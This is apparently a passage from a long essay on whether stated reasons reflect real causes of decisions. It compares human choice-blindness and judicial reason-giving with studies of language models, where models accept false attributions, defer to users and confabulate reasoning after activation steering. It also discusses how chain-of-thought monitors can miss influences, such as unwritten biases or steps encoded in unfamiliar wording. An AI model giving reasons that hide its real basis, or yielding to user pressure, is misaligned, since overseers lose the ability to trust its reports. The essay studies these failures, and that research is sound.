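The evidence comes from a handful of people whose brains were unusual even before the surgery. *A little history goes a long way* leaves unresolved whether some patients' brains had reorganized in ways that changed what the right half could do. The "stand up" experiment needed a patient whose right half could read. Not every patient's remarks made sense of what his hand had done. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, describes a patient named Joe whose left hand drew a cowboy hat in response to the word "Texas", but whose comments showed no insight into why. The experiments establish that a person can explain an action fluently without any access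 to its cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

### Swapped preferences among people who rate chatbots

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of replies. Wu had 50 online workers compare 20 such pairs each. In four of each worker's trials, the next page showed the rejected reply, labeled as the worker's choice, and asked for a justification. The workers objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

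| Study | What the experimenters changed | Changes people reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues | The chosen face, with a card trick | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues | Positions on moral issues | 33–50% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Ratings of faces | about 59% |
| Grassi and colleagues | The chosen color photograph, on a screen | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | The chosen face, on a screen | 60% |
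| Wu | The preferred chatbot reply | 9% |

These rates vary too much for a single figure to describe how often people miss a swapped choice. In both of Grassi's experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been confident in the original choice. Wu's workers may not have cared much which reply was better. They agreed with the preferences already recorded for those pairs only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

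The reasons workers gave in Wu's study are more revealing than the 91% of swaps that went unreported. The worker's reasons drew on the swapped reply in only 21% of the swapped trials. One worker had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other reply for the "specific and accurate information" that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. In 34.5% of trials, the reasons fitted the reply the worker had chosen. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to trace to either reply, as in "Good response. I like it."

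So clear cases of inventing reasons for an imposed choice made up about a fifth of the total. Workers whose reasons fitted their original choice may have been describing that choice roughly accurately, even though the wrong text was displayed. Wu also counted a swap as missed if a worker criticized the displayed reply without explicitly saying it was the wrong one. Nine workers who never objected later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

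### Telling a model it chose the other reply

Wu gave 200 pairs of replies to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained why. Wu then congratulated the model on preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then called it "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told it had preferred that reply.

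The workers could no longer see both replies and had to rely on memory, whereas the model's first answer was still in the conversation. A model processes the whole conversation each time it replies, so to catch the error it only had to compare the user's message with what it had written a few lines earlier. Workers with a signed note of each choice would probably have caught most of the swaps too. The difference between the model's 1.5% and the workers' 91% therefore does not show that models know their own choices better.

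Wu then had the models give only a label in the first round, without reasons. Acceptance of false attributions rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution. Wu suggests that those six reread the two replies, while models like R1 had been checking the user's claim against their own written reasons. A model that rereads the replies might prefer the same one again and object for that reason. A model can use either method without knowing how it made the first choice.

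Even in this version, the label was in the conversation, so R1 could have read it and corrected the user. R1 may have given the label little weight, or it may have deferred to the user. Deference was common in another condition, where Wu correctly named the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and urged the model to reconsider. Thirteen models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. The models that went along with a false attribution might therefore resemble Grassi's participants, who noticed the swaps but assumed they were supposed to continue.

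A closer equivalent of the card trick would be to edit the transcript so that the model's first answer named the other reply. The model would then have no record of its original choice. But it could still object after judging the replies again, so even then an objection would not show that it knew what it had originally chosen.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Researchers can examine a model's choice more directly than a person's because they can record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They can then train a probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict something from those numbers, such as the answer the model will give.

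Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models that had not had the special training of reasoning models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions after writing out its reasoning. The researchers took the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, sorted them by the model's eventual answer, and averaged each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

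w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

If the activations for a new question point in roughly the same direction as *w*, the probe predicts a yes. Cox and colleagues evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answers yes than to one it answers no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The averages below come from their figures for the five models.

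| Task | Example | Average AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | A soldier uses an iPhone at Iwo Jima | 0.996 | 1 point |
| Social norms | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.996 | none |
| Sports | Could Kylian Mbappé have gone in "studs up"? | 0.91 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.75 | 10 points |

The probes predicted answers best on tasks where reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy. A model that already associates iPhones with a different century doesn't need to reason to spot the anachronism. On logical deduction, where working through the order of the books helps, the probes were much less accurate at predicting the answer from activations before the reasoning. Sports questions fit the pattern less closely, since the probes predicted the answers fairly well even though reasoning still helped.

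Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On exam questions that mainly test recall, a probe could predict the final answer with high accuracy early in the chain of thought, before another language model could do so from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and improved gradually during the reasoning. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

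Boppana and colleagues call the surplus reasoning "performative", but a person who is fairly sure of an answer may still sincerely check it. Some of the visible hesitation may also be genuine, since backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the model's leaning.

An early leaning may affect what the model writes next. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the probability a model gave each option when answering without reasoning. When Mistral-7B strongly favored one option on common-sense questions, it wrote shorter chains, offered fewer arguments against the alternatives, and was more likely to support its initial answer. Some of this is expected, since the model is likely to be confident on easy questions, which also need little argument. But the pattern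 also held when the model was confidently wrong, and reasoning rarely corrected the error. Engel's survey described a similar effect in people, who reassess ambiguous evidence to fit a first impression.

### Imposing an answer from inside

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs, usually by adding a chosen direction to them. If the model then behaves differently, the change caused the difference. Anthropic researchers used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model internally represented the word "rabbit" before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

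Cox and colleagues steered the models using the direction their probe had found, *w*. At every token after the question, they replaced the activations *x* with *x* + α*w*, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes toward "no". This often reversed answers that had been correct. Adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction reversed fewer answers, but still many in the smaller models.

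The reasoning often changed to suit the imposed answer. One model correctly rejected a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi shooting a free throw. When the model was steered toward yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and found the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a false premise to support the answer. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. After reading that limes were the cheapest fruit, one model repeated the fact and then called it implausible.

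This is the closest parallel in a model to the man with the shovel, since the experimenters supplied the cause and the model wrote text that made sense of it. But the results are messier than the best examples suggest. Cox and colleagues checked their grading on 200 randomly chosen cases. The first round had classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues argue that coherent confabulations show the model's reasoning ability was intact, but more than half of this sample was incoherent. Strong steering damages a model's writing in general, and one steered response contained the nonsense word "choyevness".

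The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer. In the limes example, it may have only pushed the last few words toward "no" without changing any earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer as a further test.

Their method had almost no effect on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict its answer well. They suspect that such models rely more on what they write. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an outside tool. A probe could predict these decisions with high confidence, in some cases before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

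### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when asked how it had added 36 and 59, but it had used at least two methods at once. One estimated that the total was in the nineties. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, since 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, and combining the two results gave 95.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, its explanation is much like a shopper's remark about the knit of a stocking, in that both give the reason anyone would expect. Claude may also have taken the question to be how to add the numbers, rather than how it had added them, and answered that question well.

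Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Two studies of other models make the general finding more believable, because both describe ways of adding that differ from the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and propose that the models add by rotating these points, as one might add hours on a clock. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that solves several small remainder problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders when the total is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

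Claude's descriptions of its calculations were sometimes accurate. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out steps that included the square root of 64, and the researchers found internal features for that step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When the prompt hinted at an answer to the cosine problem, it sometimes worked backward, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

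### Parallel computation and sequential text

Barez and colleagues argue that mismatches like these are to be expected from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer represents many features in overlapping sets of numbers, and it can reach an answer by several routes at once. A model asked to divide 24 by 3 may recall the answer as a fact, recognize it from the multiplication table for 8, and carry out the division, all at once. Text is sequential, so they conclude that a chain of thought can follow at most one of these routes. If researchers block one route, another may take over, which makes it hard to tell which one produced the original answer. Barez and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses, based mostly on smaller models.

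The argument shows that a chain of thought can't record the whole computation, but a rationale can be faithful without doing so. Human brains also do a great deal in parallel, yet the card sorters in Ericsson and Simon's review almost always followed the rule they had stated.

The computation is also partly sequential. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it writes the next token. In a long problem, it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as it does with the third side of the triangle. Barez and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for questions a model can answer without writing down intermediate results, such as 24 ÷ 3 or 36 + 59. It is weaker for problems that take many steps, where Cox's and Boppana's probes also had the most trouble predicting the answer in advance.

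### What a probe can miss

A probe that predicts a model's answer may have detected an impression that makes the answer likely rather than a decision, just as a lawyer can correctly predict a ruling from the briefs before the judge has decided. Cox and colleagues make this point about their own probes, which seem to detect general concepts such as "impossible" more than anything like "my answer is no". An early leaning can also change, as it often did when they inserted a misleading chain of thought.

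The point at which a probe can read the model's answer also varies. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that had to decide whether to act or hold back. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, barely above the 0.63 achieved from the text alone. At the end it rose to 0.976. This suggests that the model decided late, although a probe placed after the reasoning may only be detecting what the model has just written.

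A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which a model mentions several candidates before settling on one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A second probe, at the same point, identified the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, barely above its chance rate of 18.6%. Someone who tested a probe only just before the model named its final answer could easily conclude that the model had already decided, when the probe had only detected the next word.

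This objection applies less to the probes that Cox and colleagues placed before the reasoning, where the next word is not usually the answer. It may not undermine Boppana's result either. When Han and colleagues tested a reasoning model on general exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. But they changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so they can't tell what made the difference.

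Even information that can be read from inside a model may not affect its answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that successfully read the carried digits inside Olmo-3-7B as it added numbers of up to six digits. Dalton then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 in problems where this should change only one digit of the answer. One method produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 test cases with the fully trained model and in 1.6% with an earlier version, while another method never produced it.

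The carries may play no part in the answer, or the model may use them in a form these methods didn't capture. But anyone relying on the probes alone could have concluded that the model adds by carrying the one, as Claude said it did.

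## Whether writing reasons changes the decision

Dalton could read the carried digits inside a model but could not show that they affected its answers. Written reasons may likewise have no effect on the decisions they accompany. Researchers can test this by requiring people to write reasons, or by altering what a model has written. If reasons help to produce a decision, these interventions should sometimes change the outcome.

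Whether writing reasons changes a person's decision depends largely on when they write them. Lawyers say that some rulings "won't write". Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* that a judgment that seemed sound in the judge's head can look unbalanced on the page. The judge may then change the ruling, if that is still possible. Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote their reasons after ruling and could not change their decisions, so the 45-point gap between the two generals might have been smaller if the judges had written first.

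### Chinese judges who wrote first

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Zhuang Liu tested whether writing reasons makes serving judges less biased. The judges read about a woman who was robbed by three men as she drove out of her garage. She chased their motorcycle and hit it with her car, and one of the men died. The judges decided whether this was legitimate self-defense and, if not, how long she should spend in prison. Some also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, which had no bearing on self-defense.

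In Liu's first account of the experiment, judges who decided straight away gave the corrupt official an average of 2.04 years, compared with 0.74 years when the file didn't mention a bribe. Judges who wrote reasons first gave 0.96 and 0.62 years. Writing therefore cut the effect of the bribe from 1.30 years to 0.34. With only 97 judges in these groups, chance alone would produce a reduction that large about 7% of the time.

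The judges also sentenced a thief who, in some files, had recently served time for another theft. Chinese law treats that as a reason for a longer sentence, and it added about a year whether or not the judges wrote their reasons first. Writing first therefore did not simply make the sentences more alike.

The writing itself may not have helped, though. Another group wrote nothing but had to wait a minute before deciding, and for them the bribe added only 0.33 years. Liu also asked the judges who wrote to give reasons that would justify each of the two verdicts, which an ordinary opinion doesn't require. They therefore had to think about the case for acquitting a corrupt official, which a judge drafting an opinion that convicts her can avoid. They took about two minutes longer than the judges who decided straight away, and were less confident (64% against 72%). This is decent evidence that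 stopping to think changes decisions, but weaker evidence that writing does.

In another experiment, Liu directly compared writing reasons before a decision with writing them afterward. Judges decided whether a poor defendant should pay full compensation for causing harm. Of the 37 who wrote their reasons first, 65% ordered full compensation, compared with 32% of the 44 who decided first. A reader who saw only a judge's decision and reasons would not know which had come first.

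Having someone else write the reasons seems to remove the benefit. Liu found that delegating the writing, as American judges often do to their law clerks, reinforced the judges' biases. Liu and Li (2024) expect a similar effect when a judge decides, an AI system drafts the reasons, and the judge revises the draft, which they consider the typical way for judges to use AI. But their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence that this process amplifies bias.

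### Weaker effects in Sweden and the United States

Zenker and colleagues mailed a short case to Swedish judges, and 239 professional and 372 lay judges replied. In the case, a witness to an assault had recently served two years for weapons offenses, and the judges rated how much this damaged his credibility. Before rating it, some judges had to give reasons why it would be damaged and why it would not.

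Seven of the 143 professionals who gave no reasons thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness, compared with none of the 96 who did. Zenker and colleagues put the probability that giving reasons lowered the professionals' ratings at 87%, which they call weak evidence at best. For the lay judges, the probability was 38%, so giving reasons was slightly more likely to have raised their ratings than lowered them.

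The professional groups may have differed, because the questionnaire that required reasons took longer to fill in and fewer judges returned it. Zenker and colleagues also excluded anyone who left the reasons blank, so the remaining judges may already have been more careful than average. There was little bias to remove anyway, since about three-quarters of the professionals thought the conviction irrelevant without any prompting.

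American law has required federal agencies to explain their regulations since 1946, and later presidents also required them to calculate costs and benefits. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) tested simple versions of both requirements on ordinary American adults. In one experiment, 4,679 people decided whether to support a highway bill that the researchers attributed at random to Democrats or Republicans. Some had to explain their attitude in a few sentences before choosing. In another experiment, 1,975 people chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease. The researchers described the responses either as saving lives or as preventing deaths.

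| Who decided | Influence measured | Without reasons first | With reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese judges (Liu) | Extra prison time for an irrelevant bribe | 1.30 years | 0.34 years |
| Swedish professional judges (Zenker and colleagues) | Share who held the conviction against the witness | 24% | 21% |
| Swedish lay judges (Zenker and colleagues) | Share who held the conviction against the witness | 37% | 38% |
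| American adults (Chen and Libgober) | Extra support for a bill from one's own party | 30 points | 30 points |
| American adults (Chen and Libgober) | Shift toward the risky option when the wording changed | 28 points | 24 points |

The four-point reduction in the last row could easily be chance. Giving reasons helped somewhat more in a third experiment, on crop insurance. People who decided straight away supported the program equally whether it would create 500 jobs or 2,500. Among people who gave reasons first, support was about ten points higher for the larger number, a borderline result.

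The highway result shows that people may be able to give reasons for a view without reconsidering it. Someone who likes a bill because their own party proposed it can write that the country needs better roads, and then support it as before. Calculating the costs and benefits reduced the effect of party by 11 points, apparently because people attempted the calculation rather than because they got it right. Liu's judges also had to take a step they might otherwise have skipped, arguing for both verdicts. The Swedish judges had to do this too, but it had little effect on them.

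These experiments all concern biases, but having to give reasons might also affect how strictly people apply a rule. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) report four preregistered experiments on cases where the formal rule leads to an unfair result. The experiments tested whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule, and whether it changes how much an earlier ruling influences them.

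Katz and Zamir (2026) later compared humans with language models in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They report that requiring reasons affected human decisions but had little effect on those of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions by models, laypeople and legal professionals. Models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness in both their decisions and their reasoning. When requiring reasons has little effect on a ruling, the written reasons probably explain the ruling more than they shape it.

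### Cutting, corrupting and replacing a chain of thought

Researchers can stop a model in the middle of its chain of thought, change the text, and let it continue, which they can't do with a judge's thoughts halfway through an opinion. Lanham and colleagues made such tests of models standard in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In the triangle problem, with legs of 5 and 12, the model writes that the third side is 13 and adds the sides to get 30.

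| Alteration | In the triangle problem | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop after "the third side is 13" and demand an answer | Whether the model needs the remaining steps |
| Insert an error | Change 13 to 14 | Whether the answer follows the text (31) or the question (30) |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps but keep their meaning | Whether the exact wording matters |
| Replace with filler | Put a row of dots in place of the steps | Whether extra length is enough without any content |

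*Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls a chain of thought necessary if altering it changes the answer. It recommends this standard because a chain can fit the answer perfectly even when the model answered directly from the question. In early tests, cutting or corrupting the steps sometimes made models less accurate and sometimes left their answers unchanged.

If a model still answers 30 after reading that the third side is 14, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read it closely and noticed the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore distinguishes between whether a model needs its reasoning and whether that reasoning constrains what the model writes next. Similarly, a student may need their notes for a long calculation but can still reject a wrong number in them.

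Recent results differ sharply between models. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports tests in which models answered questions by working through a fixed series of written steps, using documents that could contradict what they had learned in training. Inserting an error into these steps cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 64%, from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models changed by between −3% and +7%, although the same procedure had made them more accurate. The Claude models may have corrected the errors, or the steps may have helped for reasons unrelated to their content, such as making the replies longer.

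### When breaking the format changes the answer

A changed answer can also mislead. When the same researchers stopped Gemini after the second step and forced it to answer, its accuracy fell to 32.6%, well below the 44.7% average for answering from memory with no reasoning. If the missing steps were the only problem, Gemini should have done about as well as it did without any steps. The researchers suspect that stopping it early left it partway through a format it could no longer complete.

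*Why2Speak* had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23%, but the model also stayed silent at more than half of the moments when it should have spoken.

The researchers then cut the reasoning off halfway, and 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes were toward speaking, which is what the model did when it didn't reason. Disrupting the reasoning had returned the model to this default, so we can't conclude from the 27.7% that the missing half decided more than a quarter of the cases.

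Comparing the two figures gives a better estimate of how much the content mattered. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning prevented changes in

40.3% − 27.7% = 12.6%

of the decisions. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that size, but it is less than half of the raw 27.7%. It also covers only the first half of the reasoning, in one task, and the measure isn't very stable. When the researchers trained the model three times in the same way, starting from different random seeds, the gap came out at 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points.

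Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a different fault in error-insertion tests. Many of them use worked solutions to school math problems that end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of these solutions reduced the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 76 points. When Garcia deleted only the sentence stating the answer, the same corruption reduced accuracy by just 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the 76-point drop doesn't show that the important reasoning happens near the end.

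Garcia also left the reasoning correct and added a wrong answer at the end. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%, so the problem may be minor in the largest models. The models also read these solutions rather than writing them. When Garcia used probes on models writing their own reasoning, the models had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

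Different alterations can also give conflicting results. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examines whether models depend more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. Its estimates are small, and one of the main ones changes from positive to negative when the test uses filler instead of cutting the reasoning short. A single flip rate is therefore weak evidence of how much a model depends on what it writes. Garcia recommends first measuring how well the model does with the question alone, then finding where the text states the answer, and then corrupting the steps at every position.

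### Words cited by people and by models

Removal tests also work on short explanations that both people and models can give. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four models judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative and whether news articles contained signs of forced labor. After a correct answer, the model listed the words that supported it. People had already marked such words in the same texts.

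Brandl and Eberle hid the words the model had listed and measured how far its probability for its answer fell. If a model classified a review as negative because of the word "dreadful", hiding that word should lower the probability. Hiding the words that people had marked lowered it about as much as hiding the words the model had listed.

The models' explanations were about as faithful as a stranger's guess. Nisbett and Bellows found much the same with the job file. Observers who had never seen it explained the ratings about as well as the women who had rated the candidate. Nothing here suggests that the models had privileged access to their reasons. Their lists may have come from a general sense, which people share, of which words make a review negative. For English reviews, three of the four models agreed moderately well with people about which words mattered. Agreement was lower on forced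 labor, which takes more judgment.

The test doesn't show whether the words people marked affected their judgments. Testing that would mean hiding the words from new readers and asking them to judge the reviews. The models also needed a limit on how many words they listed. Without one, they listed about 80% of the words in a review, compared with roughly 30% for people, and a list that long would pass almost any removal test.

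Another test is to show the model only the cited words and see whether it gives the same answer. This can identify a word that a removal test misses, such as "dreadful" in a review that also says "unwatchable". But a word can be enough to produce the answer even if the model didn't use it. A model that judged a famous review by recognizing its first line would probably still call the single word "dreadful" negative.

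### Why hard problems need written steps

Tests like these measure whether a model used its text on a particular occasion. There is also a more general argument that a model must use its text to solve some problems, because they need more steps in a row than the model has layers.

Suppose a puzzle gives a table of names, each pointing to another name, and asks where you end up after following 200 pointers from Alice. Nobody can look up the hundredth name without knowing the ninety-ninth. Imagine a model with 60 layers that can follow at most one pointer per layer. If *D* is the number of dependent steps and *L* the number of layers, the number of rounds it needs is at least

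D / L = 200 / 60 ≈ 3.3,

which means four rounds. After each of the first three, the model has to write a token that carries its progress forward, most simply the name it has reached. If someone changes that name, the model should end up in the wrong place.

A row of dots can't replace those names, because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out. Dots can give a model room for more calculations in parallel, and Garcia cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler served as hidden computation. But parallel calculations don't help with a puzzle in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

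Merrill and Sabharwal have proved that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't. As Garcia points out, the proof concerns what written steps make possible, so it doesn't show that any particular chain of thought uses the extra capacity. Even without written steps, a model with sixty layers can do a good deal of computation, and much of what people find hard doesn't involve a long chain of dependent steps. Recalling an obscure date, for example, may take a model very few.

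The length of that chain also explains a result that seems to contradict the argument. Anthropic reports that in the hint tests by Chen and colleagues, models were on average less faithful on harder questions. The hints gave the answer away, and copying a letter takes hardly any steps however hard the question is, so harder questions didn't force more of the reasoning into the open. The argument applies to a hint test only if the hint itself is hard to use.

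### Hints too complex to use silently

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran such a test in August 2025. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer on their own, along with clues to the answers, so a right answer was good evidence that the model had used the clue. Some of the clues were too complex for a model to use without a chain of thought. An example would be a clue that gives the answer only after several rounds of decoding.

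When models used clues of this kind, their reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that they had done so, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In the simple hint tests, by contrast, models often didn't mention the hint.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. When a model writes out the steps of decoding a clue, a monitor can detect that it used the clue even if the output includes no explicit acknowledgment. This may be enough for an overseer who wants to catch a model doing something complicated.

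The result depends on the models being unable to use the clues without writing out their reasoning. A more capable model might be able to use some of the same clues without writing anything, so the test has to become harder as models improve. Researchers can check whether a clue is too easy by seeing if the model still uses it when made to answer with no chain of thought.

### What necessary text can leave out

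A model may need to write out its calculations but not its reasons for choosing them. Suppose a model assessing a loan application has to write out sums to total a year of income and debts. The applicant's neighborhood might incline it to treat a large bonus as a one-off and leave it out, which takes so few steps that the model can do it without writing them down. The sums that follow would be correct and necessary, and corrupting them would change the result. But the applicant couldn't tell from them that the bonus would have been counted for someone from a different neighborhood.

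To find out whether the neighborhood in an application affected the model's decision, an overseer would have to change the neighborhood and run the model again, as in a hint test. Altering the chain of thought wouldn't reveal it. Similarly, a judge calculating damages over 30 years needs to write out the arithmetic, but the judge's dislike of the defendant can affect the decision without being written down.

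The argument also doesn't require the written steps to be in plain language. A model could write its intermediate results in abbreviations, or in words that no longer have their usual meaning, and depend on every step even though a reader might follow very little. Paraphrasing is a partial check. If rewording the steps while keeping their ordinary meaning changes the answer, the original wording may have contained information a reader would miss. But unfamiliar wording might also disrupt a model, as neutral filler did with Qwen, so this test needs a comparison too, such as rewording a passage that has no bearing on the answer.

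## Evidence from court records and ordinary model use

Experimenters know what influenced a decision because they introduced the influence themselves. In real cases, someone who doubts a stated reason needs another source, such as a document the decision-makers wrote for their own use. Two US Supreme Court cases depended on such documents.

### The prosecutors' file

In 1987, Timothy Foster stood trial in Georgia for murdering a 79-year-old widow. Five of the 42 people who qualified for the jury were Black. The judge excused one of them because a close friend of hers was related to Foster, and the prosecutors used peremptory challenges to remove the other four. Foster's lawyers objected under *Batson*, which the Supreme Court had decided months earlier. District Attorney Stephen Lanier gave eleven reasons for removing Marilyn Garrett and eight for removing Eddie Hood, and none of them was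 race. The trial judge accepted his reasons, the jury sentenced Foster to death, and Georgia's highest court upheld the result.

Foster later used the state's open records law to obtain 103 pages of the prosecution's file. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), reproduced by FindLaw, describes the file. On four copies of the jury list, someone had highlighted the Black jurors' names in green, with a key explaining that green "represents Blacks". A handwritten list headed "definite NO's" had six names, and the first five were those of the Black jurors. Garrett was on that list, but Lanier had told the trial court that she was merely "questionable" and that he decided to remove her only when a challenge became free that morning.

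Other reasons failed when the Court compared them with the rest of the record:

| Stated reason | What the record contained |
|---|---|
| Garrett was divorced | Prosecutors accepted three of the four divorced white jurors |
| Garrett, at 34, was too young | They accepted eight white jurors under 36 |
| The defense didn't ask Garrett about insanity, alcohol or publicity | The transcript has several questions to her on each topic |
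| Hood had a son of about Foster's age | They accepted white jurors with sons of 17 and 20 |
| Hood's church made its members reluctant to impose death | A note in the file that the church takes no stand, followed by "NO. NO Black Church" |

Most of this evidence came from questionnaires and transcripts dating from the trial. In Sommers and Norton's experiment, a false reason was almost impossible to catch because the juror really did have the trait it cited. In Foster's case, one office had made dozens of choices from the same pool, so the Court could see how it treated white jurors with the same traits. Such comparisons are never exact. Hood's son, unlike the white jurors' sons, had a theft conviction, for stealing hubcaps, and the trial judge thought that this made the difference. Lanier had called the theft "basically the same thing" as Foster's crime.

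The file also left some doubt. Both prosecutors swore that they had not made the green marks, and nobody identified the author of the note about the church. But the state conceded that one of the two prosecutors wrote the "definite NO's" list. It also argued that the office had tracked Black jurors to defend itself under the new *Batson* rule. The Court rejected this explanation, partly because the state had never offered it in the three decades since the trial, and concluded that race had substantially motivated the removal of Garrett and Hood. Under that finding, some of Lanier's other reasons may also have counted. He had once testified that the challenges were "based on many factors and not purely on race".

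### The census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He wrote that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A group of states, cities and nonprofit organizations sued. The government gave the trial court the materials Ross had supposedly considered. It then added a memo in which he disclosed that he had been thinking about the question since early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department if it would make the request. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages.

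According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), those pages and later testimony showed that Ross began working toward the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the attorney general. The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

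In the same ruling, the Court held that Ross's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, even though the reasons he gave weren't why he made it. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only justice in the majority on both the decision's reasonableness and Ross's motive.

The 12,000 pages didn't reveal the true reason either. The trial judge found that Ross had made up his mind for reasons "unknown but unrelated to" the Voting Rights Act, and that the challengers had not proved a discriminatory motive. Showing that a rationale is false can be much easier than finding the true one.

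### Why such proof is rare

American courts usually judge a government agency's decision by the explanation it gave at the time and the record it files. They ask about officials' private thinking only when there is strong evidence of bad faith, and even in the case over the census citizenship question, the Supreme Court blocked an order for Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to testify. Courts don't overturn a decision just because officials had an additional, unstated motive, since officials often have political motives besides the ones they announce.

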